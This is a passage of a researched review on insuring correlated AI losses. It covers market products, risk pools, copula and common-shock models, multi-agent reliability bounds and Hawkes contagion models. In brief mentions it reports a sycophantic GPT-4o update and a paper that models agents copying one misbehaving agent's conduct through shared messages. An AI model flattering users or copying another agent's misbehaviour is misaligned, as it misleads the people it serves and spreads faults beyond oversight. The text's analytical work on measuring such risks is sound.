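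Munich Re has insured against drift since 2018, even though drift is a non-stationary risk. It agrees on an error rate with the customer in advance and pays out if the system does worse. Premiums rise with use, each guarantee has a limit, and regular reports can reveal a cluster of failures early. The insurer therefore doesn't have to forecast every change in the system. This works for a narrow task with a measurable error rate, but would be harder for an agent that does many kinds of work.

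Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the combined loss across policyholders who rely on the same foundation model. An existing policy might cover one customer's claim, but nobody publicly offers to insure the insurers against thousands of such claims from one fault.

Insurers may also be covering what is easy to define rather than what goes wrong most often. A companion paper to the study compares the same threats with 3,054 publicly reported incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered drift, which had no recorded incidents, while three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may be missing from the reports because a slow loss of accuracy rarely makes the news, so insurers can't use these counts to estimate how many claims to expect.

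Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, found similar problems with incident data in *Understanding AI risk* (2026). According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, incident reports in four databases grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year. Over five years, the lowest rate would multiply reported incidents by 3.7 and the highest by 11. Eling warns that the figures partly reflect wider use of AI and changes in reporting, and should not be used as estimates of insured losses.

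According to Eling, insurers can cover operational errors with clear causes and limited losses, as well as certain liability claims and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Failures that hit many organisations at once are much harder to insure, as are losses for which responsibility is unclear. Leung and colleagues largely agree, though both assessments rely on judgement rather than claims data.

### Six ways to share a correlated loss

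Leung and colleagues compare six arrangements that could make foundation model concentration more insurable. They expect these to form in roughly the order shown.

| Arrangement | Constraint it relaxes | Why it has or has not formed |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity from the AI provider | Uncertain legal costs for the customer | Exists for copyright and similar claims; providers refuse open-ended liability |
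| Diversification by customers | Dependence on one provider | Available now, because customers can arrange it themselves |
| Captive or mutual insurer | Affordability, since members keep routine losses and buy cover only for extreme ones | Plausible where members face similar risks |
| Reinsurance pool | Independence and affordability, across many insurers | Hard to define who should belong |
| Catastrophe bond | Limited insurance capital | No agreed event that would trigger payment |
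| Government backstop | Losses too large for private capital | No AI disaster has yet forced governments to act |

Provider indemnities leave most of the loss with the customer. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. A company that pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million to a faulty answer could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI.

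Diversifying across AI providers might reduce risk less than customers hope. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* that the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warned in November 2026 that AI losses can spread even where providers differ. Their research draws on 50 expert interviews, according to Леви in *Разные ИИ-сервисы могут совершать одинаковые ошибки*, and points to shared models and similar data. Interviews can't measure how likely such losses are, but the tests of shared errors described earlier support the concern.

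OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, insurers that a company owns to insure itself. A captive may save on tax, but it leaves the loss with the same owner unless it buys reinsurance. A mutual is owned by its policyholders, who share losses. Trout and colleagues favour one for the leading AI developers, partly because the members would have a reason to check each other's safety. With so few members, these checks may be more valuable than the loss sharing.

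A pool doesn't remove the correlation either. If ten insurers each need $490 million for the same fault, a pool of the ten needs $4.9 billion. The cost falls only if the capital also backs unrelated risks, such as earthquakes, that are unlikely to cause large losses in the same year. Large reinsurers can do this as long as AI losses stay small relative to everything else they cover.

Catastrophe bonds bring in outside investors, who earn interest but lose their money if a specified event occurs. Nobody has found a good triggering event for AI. A bond triggered by a 12-hour outage would have paid nothing for OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, because the service stayed up. Investors also have to put up the full amount in advance, which makes the cover expensive. Such bonds already exist in cyber insurance, where they provide about 0.5% of cover.

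Trout and colleagues, like CSIS, look to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the US law on nuclear accidents, as a model for covering the largest losses. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government acts as a backstop. The companies therefore lose a great deal of their own money before taxpayers lose any. According to Trout and colleagues, the US terrorism programme set up after September 2001 works more like a subsidy, and they cite evidence that it encourages people to take more risk. CSIS adds that a law for AI would have to define a qualifying disaster in advance, or lawsuits over the definition could take up the law's first decade.

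### Whether nuclear insurance is a good precedent

Nuclear power is also Trout and colleagues' main evidence that insurers can price a new and dangerous technology. In the 1970s, with hardly any accidents to learn from, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. For a hundred reactors, that is the difference between a serious incident every four years and one every 200. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude.

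Nuclear insurers employed engineers and inspected the plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, backed by a mutual insurer that charged safer plants lower premiums. Serious incidents became much rarer, though Trout and colleagues do not separate the effect of insurance from that of regulation and better equipment.

This is good evidence that inspection can partly make up for missing loss data. But an estimate of the right order of magnitude can still be wrong by a factor of three, which is a large error in a premium. AI also changes much faster than reactors. CSIS adds that the United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites under one regulator, whereas companies have built foundation models into millions of business processes. The precedent therefore suits the few companies that develop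 those models better than the many that use them.

### Who gains from the warnings

Trout and colleagues think companies could buy AI agent cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. With today's limit of about $50 million per policy, a company would need twenty policies to reach $1 billion.

The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and runs a certification scheme for AI agents. The company gains if businesses believe their existing policies are inadequate and that a specialist can do better. Trout and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest where they compare AIUC's standard with its rivals.

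Some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, replied that large companies had held back from AI because of legal liability. If he is right, customers want insurance, but their demand doesn't show that the warnings are accurate.

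The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that the concerns will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims and expect a dedicated market to develop the way cyber insurance did. That precedent is only moderately encouraging, because cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and Trout and colleagues report that it covers only 28% of an insured company's losses in the average breach.

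Others who warn of a gap have interests too. Aon, which earns money by arranging insurance, repeated its warning in November, according to *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* (Visavadia, 2026). In Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the head of the AI insurer Testudo says the billions of dollars of cover that AI developers want "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the CSIS report, which recommends that governments license independent bodies to verify AI systems, an idea that Fathom developed.

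The two sides disagree less about correlated losses than they appear to. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures at AI providers for now, so the billions in cover they predict would probably leave out the loss that worries Kalinich. The exclusion could also remove some of the cover companies think they are buying. Trout and colleagues would exclude hallucinations by the underlying model, yet hallucination is one of the risks insurers most often advertise in AI policies. To apply the exclusion, an insurer would need detailed logs showing whether a wrong answer came from the provider's model or from the way the customer set it up.

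Claims data could show whether insurers are charging enough for the AI risks they do cover, but little is public. Armilla and AIUC had sold liability policies for less than two years when Leung and colleagues surveyed the market. Munich Re has sold its AI cover since 2018 but does not publish the losses.

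## Modelling losses that arrive together

Insurers have to decide how much capital to hold for a bad year before they have the claims data to estimate one, so they need a model of how AI losses depend on each other. Some models specify what causes the shared losses, some describe only the pattern, and a few assume nothing about dependence. Methods that assume less usually support weaker conclusions.

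### Common shocks

A common-shock model divides each system's losses into its own and those that come from events affecting many systems. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) writes the number of losses at system j up to time t as

N_j(t) = C(t) + I_j(t)

C counts the shared shocks and I_j counts the losses that affect only system j. Both are Poisson counts, and they are independent of each other. In a more flexible version, each shock hits a given system only with probability p. If shocks occur at rate c and every system has the same total loss rate λ, the correlation between two systems' loss counts is

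Correlation = c·p² / λ

Very different shocks can produce the same correlation. Take a thousand AI deployments that each average one loss per hundred years:

| | Limited shock | Total shock |
|---|---|---|
| How often it occurs | Once in 20 years | Once in 2,000 years |
| Share of deployments it hits | 10% | 100% |
| Correlation between deployments | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Expected losses in a year without a shock | 5 | 9.5 |
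| Expected losses in a year with one | About 105 | About 1,000 |
| Chance of seeing no shock in ten years | 61% | 99.5% |

The two portfolios also have the same mean and the same standard deviation, so the variance formula cannot tell them apart. An insurer with enough capital for 105 losses would survive the limited shock and go bankrupt in the total one. (The total shock is the beta-factor model with a beta factor of 0.05.)

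Shocks can also vary in size. In *Linear Risk Sharing in Community-Based Insurance* (2026), each shock is the same size for everybody, but members of the pool differ in their exposure to it. That would suit an outage at a model provider, which lasts equally long for all customers but costs a bank more than a bakery. *Assessing continuous common-shock risk through matrix distributions* (2025) adds a version in which risks go through a shared phase and then separate. That version might describe companies that start on the same model and later upgrade at different times.

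Common-shock models are easy to scrutinize because each shock is named and an engineer can dispute its rate. Their weakness is that somebody has to list the shocks, and any shock left off the list gets a probability of zero. A list from early 2026 would probably have included an outage at a big model provider, but not a mistake by one testing company that let three developers' models onto the internet.

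### How a copula works

With a copula, a modeller doesn't need to know what causes the shared losses. The modeller chooses a loss distribution for each risk, and then separately chooses a rule for how the losses move together. Sklar's theorem, which Awiszus and colleagues state in their review of cyber-insurance models, guarantees that any joint distribution splits up in this way:

F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d))

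F₁(x₁) is the probability that the first loss is at most x₁, and so on for the others. F is the probability that all d losses are that small at once, and C is the copula. An insurer would normally use it in a simulation:

1. Draw a number between 0 and 1 for each risk, using the copula to relate the numbers. A draw of 0.99 means a loss that only 1% of years exceed.
2. Convert each draw into money with that risk's own distribution. A draw of 0.99 might mean $2 million for a chatbot and $80 million for an agent that makes payments.
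3. Add up the losses, and repeat many thousands of times.

The output is a distribution of total losses, from which the insurer can read off, for example, the loss to expect once in 200 years.

A Gaussian copula gets its draws from normal variables with a chosen correlation, ρ. A t copula starts with the same variables but multiplies them all by one shared random factor. This factor is usually close to 1, but occasionally it is large, and many of the risks become extreme together. As the textbook chapter *Copulas* explains, the strength of this effect depends on a parameter called the degrees of freedom, ν. As ν increases, large factors become rarer and the t copula approaches the Gaussian one.

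### Same correlation, different extremes

Tail dependence is the chance that one risk has an extreme year, given that another does, as "extreme" comes to mean ever rarer years. For a Gaussian copula it is zero at any correlation below 1. For a t copula it is

Tail dependence = 2·T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

T(x) is the probability that a Student t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom falls below x. With ρ = 0.5 and ν = 3, the square root is 1.155, T is 15.6%, and the tail dependence is about 31%.

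The difference is already large in years that an insurer has to plan for. Both copulas below have a correlation of 0.5.

| How extreme a year the first risk has | Chance the second has one too, if independent | Gaussian copula | t copula, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 20 | 5% | 24% | 36% |
| Worst 1 in 100 | 1% | 13% | 33% |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 32% |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 2% | 31% |

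Zero tail dependence is often misunderstood. As Liu (2025) explains in *Why Gaussian Copulas Look Dense at Corners but Have Zero Tail Dependence*, it describes only the limit. At every level in the table, Gaussian losses still reach extremes together far more often than independent ones, but this link weakens quickly as losses become more extreme.

Losses with zero correlation can also have tail dependence. A t copula with ν = 3 and a correlation of zero has a tail dependence of about 12%. Two AI products could therefore look unrelated in every ordinary year and still fail together in some of the worst ones.

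Even 1,000 years of records might not be enough to tell the two copulas apart. In that time, the first risk would have about ten 1-in-100 years. The second risk would also reach its 1-in-100 level in one or two of those years under the Gaussian copula, and in three or four under the t copula.

The choice of copula can determine who bears a loss and whether diversification works. *NatPar* (2026), a study of climate insurance, kept the correlation between regions fixed and replaced a Gaussian copula with a t copula. The change moved the cost of the most extreme events from policyholders back to the insurer. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) simulated portfolios of 100 and 200 policies with a Gumbel copula, which also has tail dependence. Doubling the number of policies did not reduce the price the insurer had to charge.

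### The mortgage models of 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, large banks and credit-rating agencies used David Li's Gaussian copula model, published in 2000, to assess securities built from pools of loans. Banks cut each pool into slices, and the safest slice lost money only after a large share of the loans had defaulted. Its rating therefore depended almost entirely on how often loans defaulted together.

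Suppose a pool has 1,000 loans, each with a 1% chance of default in a year, and the copula has a correlation of 0.2.

| Defaults in one year | Gaussian copula | t copula, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | Once in about 240 years | Once in about 35 years |
| More than 300 | Once in about 61,000 years | Once in about 180 years |

A slice that loses money only after 300 defaults looks almost perfectly safe in the Gaussian column. In the t column, a bank that owned a few dozen such slices from unrelated pools should expect losses within a decade. The real pools were also related. House prices fell across the United States, and borrowers in different states defaulted at the same time.

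The Gaussian copula was only part of the failure. Lenders had also estimated default rates from years of rising house prices, and a t copula with the same inputs would have used the same low rates. An insurer could easily repeat both mistakes with AI. If it fitted a Gaussian copula to a few quiet years of AI claims, it would be assuming that the worst losses mostly occur separately, based on data that contains none of those losses.

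### Borrowing distributions from other risks

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) suggests a way to start modelling without AI data. A company takes the loss distribution of a similar, better-understood process, adjusts the average for AI's expected performance, and adds a small chance of an extreme failure. It then refits this "lookalike" distribution as real AI data arrive.

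The paper works through a warehouse business with three stages:

| Stage | Without AI | With AI, normally | With AI, rare failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand (error, %) | Normal, standard deviation 15 | Normal, standard deviation 10 | Lognormal, average 3.7 |
| Picking items (time) | Gamma, average 10 | Gamma, average 8 | Pareto, with a heavy tail |
| Delivery (time) | Lognormal, average about 3 | Lognormal, average about 2.4 | Weibull |

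Perrier joins the stages in two ways, with a Gaussian copula and with a Markov chain in which the system moves between normal operation, minor failure and major failure with set probabilities. Because the inputs are invented, the results illustrate the method and are not evidence about AI.

| | No AI | AI picks items | AI at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula: average total | 13.0 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
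| Copula: average of the worst 5% | 50 | 45 | 63 |
| Markov chain: average total | 39.6 | 40.4 | 43.9 |
| Markov chain: average of the worst 5% | 130 | 166 | 211 |

In both models, the worst cases get worse if AI runs everything. If AI only picks items, the worst cases improve in the copula model but get worse in the Markov chain.

The analogies also differ in quality. The best one is for warehouse picking, where a robot with an AI vision system does the same physical job as an older machine. The older machine's records should be useful for predicting jams and breakdowns, but they contain no cases of a vision system misreading a new label in every warehouse on the same morning.

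The lognormal shape used for delivery comes from research on road travel times. But drones don't sit in traffic, and a regulator could ground the whole fleet at once, which rarely happens to vans. The road data support a long tail in general, but not the specific one used here.

The case is weakest for forecasting. Perrier describes the rare AI errors as extreme, but they average 3.7, while ordinary AI errors average about 8 in size, so the rare failures make the forecasts more accurate. The copula model also appears to add forecast errors to the total with their plus or minus signs, since the picking and delivery times alone add up to its average of 13. If so, a forecast that is 20% too low would cancel out a long delay.

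Perrier suggests using a language model to generate stand-in data until real data exist, and gives an example prompt requesting five forecast errors from a system that is "accurate most of the time but occasionally produces large outliers". The generated data will mostly reflect the prompt, so a good fit to them would confirm only what the modeller already believed.

Refitting to real data is the soundest part of the proposal. If an AI picker fails on 2% of days, a year of operation should contain about seven failures, enough to correct a bad first guess. But none of the lookalikes supplies the dependence between stages. Perrier assumes it, using a Gaussian copula, which has no tail dependence, even though all three stages would fail badly together if one faulty model ran them all.

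### What cyber insurance can lend

Cyber insurance is a more natural source of methods for modelling dependent losses, because companies already suffer losses through shared software. Researchers in that field have modelled the dependence with both shared causes and copulas. Awiszus and colleagues report that Böhme and Kataria linked different firms' losses with a t copula in 2006. Zeller and Scherer built a model in which each attack has a strength and a set of companies it hits, but they had not yet fitted it to real losses.

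*Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) presents a two-regime model that an AI insurer could adapt. In the standard regime, customers have separate outages, with some correlation between cloud providers. In the stressed regime, one provider fails and all its customers lose service for the same length of time.

The model then calculates a customer's losses over the course of the outage. Suppose a firm loses €2,700 a day, the outage lasts five days, and a backup plan starts after two days and cuts the daily loss to 40%, or €1,080. The firm loses 2 × €2,700 + 3 × €1,080 = €8,640 during the outage. If recovery takes another two days and daily losses fall steadily to zero, the firm loses a further €1,080, for a total of €9,720. Without the backup plan, it would lose €16,200.

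Lopez and Nkameni use this to work out how an insurer with 5,000 small and medium-sized customers should spread its exposure across five providers. In most versions, the largest share goes to the least reliable provider, whose customers have an 81% chance of an outage each year. Premiums rise with expected losses, so unreliable providers look profitable in ordinary times. A penalty for losses in the stressed regime limits how much exposure the insurer can take on to these providers.

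The model can estimate how much an insurer would lose if a provider failed, but not how likely that failure is, which Lopez and Nkameni consider impossible to evaluate accurately. They had too little data to estimate the correlations between providers, so they chose plausible values, using a Lloyd's report as a guide.

More cyber data would help, but estimates of dependence are fragile even where data exist. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) examined a commercial database of cyber losses and found considerable uncertainty about the dependence between industries. A few very large losses can distort an ordinary correlation, so the study compared it with estimators that limit the influence of those losses.

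Extending models of cloud outages to AI adds further problems. Trout and colleagues point out that the big cloud companies have a proven record of withstanding shocks, but foundation model providers do not yet have one. Leung and colleagues think the closest comparison is a compromised software supplier, such as SolarWinds in 2020. They note that a model fault has no outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity. It may also have no clear start, so a firm like the one Lopez and Nkameni describe might not know when to switch to its backup plan.

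### No data for the tail

*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) uses subscription pricing to explain the basic problem. A company that sells AI for a flat fee resembles an insurer because it collects a fixed premium and bears the cost of heavy users. Gomes simulated 10,000 independent subscribers who each pay $50 a week. They cost the company about $300,000 a week on average, and only one week in a hundred cost more than about $310,000.

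That reassuring result assumes independence. If a faulty update made every task use twice as much computing, the weekly cost would approach $600,000, well above the $500,000 that subscribers pay. Gomes lists such an update as one of three possible shared shocks. Gomes says that AI catastrophes have not produced the loss data needed to fit tail dependence directly, and concludes that calibrating from analogues, such as cloud outages and software supply-chain incidents, is "the only path".

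It may be the only way to estimate how AI catastrophes depend on each other. But a company that can test its own AI systems can sometimes prove a limit on their joint failures without an analogue or a copula.

### What holds under any dependence

The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds give the range of joint reliability that is possible if somebody knows only how often each component succeeds. For m components that succeed with probabilities p₁ to p_m,

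max(0, p₁ + … + p_m − (m − 1)) ≤ chance that all succeed ≤ the smallest p

If four AI agents each complete their part of a job 75% of the time, and the job succeeds only when all four do, its success rate can be anywhere from 4 × 0.75 − 3 = 0 to 75%. It is 75% if all four agents fail on the same 25 jobs out of 100, and zero if each agent fails on a different 25, because every job then has a failure in it. Assuming independence would give 32%, but a success rate of zero is also consistent with the individual rates.

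The lower bound is much higher when the components are reliable. Four agents that are each 99% reliable will all succeed at least 96% of the time, and ten that are each 99.9% reliable will all succeed at least 99% of the time. For m components, the lower bound is zero whenever their average reliability is 1 − 1/m or less, which is 90% or less for ten components.

Ignoring dependence can make a system look safer or less safe than it is, depending on how its components fit together. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that if a job requires both of two agents to succeed, positive dependence makes the true success rate higher than the product of their individual rates. In their experiment with two copies of one model, both agents succeeded on 60% of missions, compared with the 38% that multiplication predicts. When one agent is a backup for the other, as in the earlier examples, positive dependence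 makes failure more likely than multiplication predicts.

### How more data can make a model worse

A company might try to improve on the bounds by fitting a copula to its test results. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if the fitted model overestimates the true joint reliability, the chance that its confidence bound is correct falls to zero as the amount of data grows.

Their example has three components that each succeed 60% of the time. Any two of them both succeed 46.5% of the time. At least two patterns fit these numbers exactly:

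| Outcome, out of 1,000 missions | Gaussian copula | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| All three succeed | 392 | 330 |
| Exactly two succeed | 219 | 404 |
| Exactly one succeeds | 185 | 0 |
| None succeeds | 204 | 265 |

If the alternative is true, someone who has tested the components only individually and in pairs will fit the Gaussian copula and find nothing wrong with it. But the copula overstates the chance that all three succeed by about 6 percentage points. With little data, the margin of error is so wide that it sometimes includes the true value. Each fourfold increase in data halves the margin but leaves the 6-point error unchanged.

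Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this with 200 simulated datasets at each of four sizes. A 95% lower bound should be at or below the true reliability in about 95% of the datasets.

| Missions in the dataset | Bound correct if the Gaussian copula is true | Bound correct if the alternative is true |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

The alternative is the worst pattern that fits the data, and real agents may behave more like the copula. Testing all three components on the same missions would also quickly reveal the error. But insurers will often have data only on single products or pairs, not on a thousand products together. A copula with the wrong tail would then fit their data well and still give them a precise but wrong answer.

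### A floor from measured overlaps

Bhardwaj and colleagues base their own certificate on the worst case among all patterns that fit the test results. With four components, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of success and failure. The unknowns are the probabilities of these combinations, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Test results limit them further. For example, if two of the components, agents A and B, succeeded together on 60% of missions, the probabilities of all combinations in which both succeed must add up to about 60%, within a margin for sampling error. Linear programming, a standard method, then finds the lowest probability that all four succeed, given these limits.

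The researchers applied this to four copies of a small model that worked on 717 missions.

| Test results included | Range that fits the measured rates exactly | Guaranteed floor, after sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents and pairs | 50.8% to 55.7% | 24.55% |
| Single agents, pairs and groups of three | 52.7% to 53.4% | 41.16% |

Adding the groups of three raised the floor from 0.2455 to 0.4116 without any new missions. All four agents actually succeeded on 53.3% of missions, so most of the remaining gap comes from the allowance for sampling error.

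The four agents had worked on the same missions, so the researchers could simply count how often all of them succeeded. Applying the usual formula for a proportion to that count gives a guaranteed rate of about 50%, which is higher than the certificate's. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend the direct count where it is available. The certificate is for systems whose parts have run together in small groups but never all at once.

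It also becomes impractical for large systems, because each extra component doubles the number of combinations. Fifty components have about a quadrillion. An insurer with a thousand deployments would have to certify small groups and combine the results, which would lower the floor by an amount nobody has worked out.

### What the floor still assumes

The certificate assumes nothing about how the agents depend on each other, but it assumes that missions are independent draws from one unchanging process. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked whether failures on one mission tended to be followed by failures on the next, and found only a weak effect. When they assumed a stronger effect than any they had measured, the floor for the four agents fell from 41.2% to 38.5%.

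That check covers only the period of the test, and the whole experiment took about four hours on a single day. It could not have detected a fault that appears once in six years, or one that arrives with next month's update. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that a certificate applies only to the tested mix of missions, model versions and arrangement of agents, and that upgrading a model voids it. They did not measure how quickly a certificate goes out of date if a system's use gradually changes. For companies that replace their models every few months, a certificate's short validity is a more serious limit than the size of the floor.

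They also offer a test for companies that want to check results as they come in. It works like a series of bets that the system is more reliable than some target. The stake grows with each success and shrinks with each failure, and the company issues a certificate if the stake ever reaches 20 times its original size. If the system's chance of success never exceeds the target, the stake reaches that level at most 5% of the time, however often the company checks.

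The certificate is permanent once issued, because the proof concerns whether the stake ever reaches that level. In one check of the software, a system earned its certificate on the 14th mission and kept it even after the researchers made the system fail 340 times in a row.

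## Modelling risks that change or trigger further events

Insurers could not rely on a certificate that stays valid through 340 failures in a row. They need a model in which the loss rate can change after the test and one loss can make another more likely. Four families of models allow for this.

| Family | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-varying rates | A loss record and a driver, such as usage | Expected losses in a future period | The driver stops tracking the risk |
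| Self-exciting processes | Exact dates of incidents | How many further incidents each one causes | A shared cause or a burst of news looks like contagion |
| Extreme value theory | The few largest observations | The likely size of rarer, larger ones | Future cases come from a different mix |
| Regime switching and agent-based simulation | Rules for behaviour in calm and in crisis | Possible paths through a crisis | There are few crises to check the rules against |

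### Choosing what drives the rate

The compound Poisson model has a fixed loss rate, λ. The simplest change is to let λ depend on something the modeller can observe, called x:

λ(t) = c · x(t)^b

The modeller estimates c and b from the loss record. If x is usage, doubling usage doubles the losses when b is 1 and raises them by 41% when b is 0.5.

A driver that fits the growth in AI incidents may still be the wrong one. In the indexes that Trout and colleagues built, incidents doubled each year while usage grew about 4.5-fold, and METR's measure of capability grows about sevenfold a year. A modeller could therefore use the calendar, usage or capability as the driver and fit the growth in incidents perfectly with any of them. The table shows what happens if usage then grows by only 50% in a year while capability grows 17-fold, the fastest of METR's estimated trends.

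| Driver | Fitted b | Next year's incidents if the old trends continue | If usage slows and capability speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | – | 2 times this year's | 2 times |
| Usage | 0.46 | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| Capability | 0.35 | 2 times | 2.7 times |

No test of fit can distinguish the three models while their drivers grow steadily together. The models' predictions diverge, and the choice between them starts to matter, only when the drivers stop growing together.

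Late reports can distort the trend too. Suppose 50 incidents happen every quarter, but only 60% of them become public by the end of that quarter. The count for the latest quarter will be about 30, so the risk will always seem to have just fallen. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) borrows a correction from epidemiology called nowcasting, which estimates the usual delay and scales up the recent counts. Its model also divides incidents by a measure of exposure suited to each kind of system, and uses Google search trends to separate changes in risk from changes in public attention. The correction works as long as the delay is stable. If journalists suddenly report incidents faster, the corrected count for the latest quarter will be too high.

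### When one incident leads to another

In a time-varying model, an incident has no effect on the next one. A Hawkes process, which Alan Hawkes defined in 1971, adds that effect. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024) gives its rate at time t as

λ(t) = λ₀ + sum of φ(t − Tᵢ) over all earlier incidents

λ₀ is the background rate, Tᵢ is the time of the i-th incident, and φ is the extra rate that an incident adds as time passes. A common choice is φ(s) = m·e^(−δs), which adds m at once and then fades at speed δ. The total area under this curve, m/δ, is the average number of further incidents that each incident causes directly. This is the branching ratio, n.

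If n is 0.8, an initial incident causes 0.8 others on average, those cause 0.64, those cause 0.512, and so on:

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n) = 1/0.2 = 5

Each initial incident therefore leads to five in total, counting itself. At a ratio of 0.9 the total is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. At 1 or above, the expected total is infinite. Some chains still die out by chance, however, and any real chain must stop when there are no more systems to affect.

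The total number of incidents varies widely around its average. At a ratio of 0.8, about 45% of initial incidents cause nothing further, so a few long chains account for most of the total. With ten initial incidents a year, the insurer should expect 50 incidents with a standard deviation of about 35, compared with 7 for a Poisson process with the same average.

Some incidents lower the rate of further incidents, because people fix the fault that caused them. Modellers can represent this with a self-inhibiting version of the model, in which φ is negative.

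### Cyberattacks that seem to spread

*Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet, 2023) fits its model to 2,528 attacks from 2021 in Hackmageddon, a public database of cyberattacks. The simplest version of the model gave a background rate of 2.7 attacks a day and a branching ratio of 0.61, meaning that each attack directly triggered an average of 0.61 more. Each initial attack therefore led to about 2.6 attacks in total, including itself.

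But attacks can also cluster because somebody has published a new software flaw that many attackers then use. Boumezoued and colleagues added a term for such flaws and tried three lists of them:

| Flaws included | Flaws published in 2021 | Branching ratio | Total attacks per initial attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.61 | 2.6 |
| Flaws named in the attack database | 128 | 0.58 | 2.4 |
| Flaws that attackers are known to have used | 175 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
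| All flaws above a minimum severity | 17,829 | 0.36 | 1.6 |

The number of attacks was the same in every row, but the longest list of outside causes cut the estimated contagion by about 40%, and a longer list might cut it further. In a simulation where the true ratio was 0.71, leaving out the outside shocks raised the estimate to 1.04, which would have wrongly implied that attacks were growing without limit.

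The average yearly number of attacks is nearly the same whichever version is right, so an insurer could charge about the same premium under all of them. But the spread of bad years and the capital the insurer needs both depend on which version is right.

The fitted decay also looks too fast for the data to measure. It implies the effect of an attack halves in about 11 hours, but the database gives only the date of each attack. The estimate must therefore depend partly on how the modellers arranged attacks within a day. *A competing risks interpretation of Hawkes processes* (2020) warns that coarse records can hide self-excitation.

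### Contagion between AI systems

Two 2026 papers apply the same arithmetic to AI. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* considers coding agents that build on each other's work. Its branching ratio is R = qκ, where κ is roughly the number of further changes connected to a faulty one and q is the chance that the fault passes along each connection. If κ is 10, a q of 8% gives a ratio of 0.8 and an average of five faulty changes. At 9% the average is ten, and at 10% it is infinite. Faults could therefore spread much further if agents checked each other's code slightly less carefully.

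*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models misbehaviour as an epidemic. One agent misbehaves by accident, and the behaviour spreads if other agents can read its messages and are willing to copy it. Both conditions held in the attack on Hugging Face. According to the paper, the branching ratio (the average number of agents that copy each misbehaving agent) depends on the deployment, so a benchmark that tests one step at a time cannot measure it.

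A company could measure the ratio by experiment. Trout and colleagues recommend "chaos testing", in which testers corrupt one agent's output and see whether the other agents stop the fault from spreading. Suppose testers do this 100 times and the fault passes directly to 80 other agents in all. The estimated ratio is 0.8, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.98, so the total number of affected agents per fault could be from under 3 to about 50. A thousand trials would narrow the range for that total to between 4 and 7.

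### Contagion or news coverage

Public records of AI incidents are much less suitable for estimating contagion. If a newspaper investigated chatbots and published 15 cases from the past year in one week, a Hawkes model fitted to the publication dates would show strong self-excitation even if the cases were unrelated. The announcements of the break-ins at Anthropic, Google and Meta would bias such a model in the same way.

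Incident databases can also miscount events. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the AI Incident Database, where human editors decide what counts as one incident, with an OECD monitor that groups news articles automatically. The OECD monitor sometimes treats a broad news story as an incident, which can create a burst of incidents that did not happen. The AI Incident Database sometimes files several related events under one title, which can hide a real burst.

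Dating incidents by when they happened removes much of the effect of news coverage, but shared causes can still make incidents cluster. Awiszus and colleagues note that a Cox process, in which a hidden shared factor changes the rate of incidents, produces clusters much as a Hawkes process does. Only the Hawkes process includes feedback from one incident to the next. This difference matters for prevention because cutting the links between agents will help if a fault spreads between them, but will do nothing if they all have the same faulty update.

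It may be some time before anyone can settle this with incident data. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent, whereas forecasting incidents is an established practice in other safety-critical fields.

### The size of the largest losses

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a dataset. For many distributions, losses above a high threshold u approximately follow a single family of curves:

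Chance that a loss above u also exceeds u + x = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ sets the scale of the large losses, and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. If ξ is negative, losses have a maximum. If it is 1 or more, the average loss is infinite.

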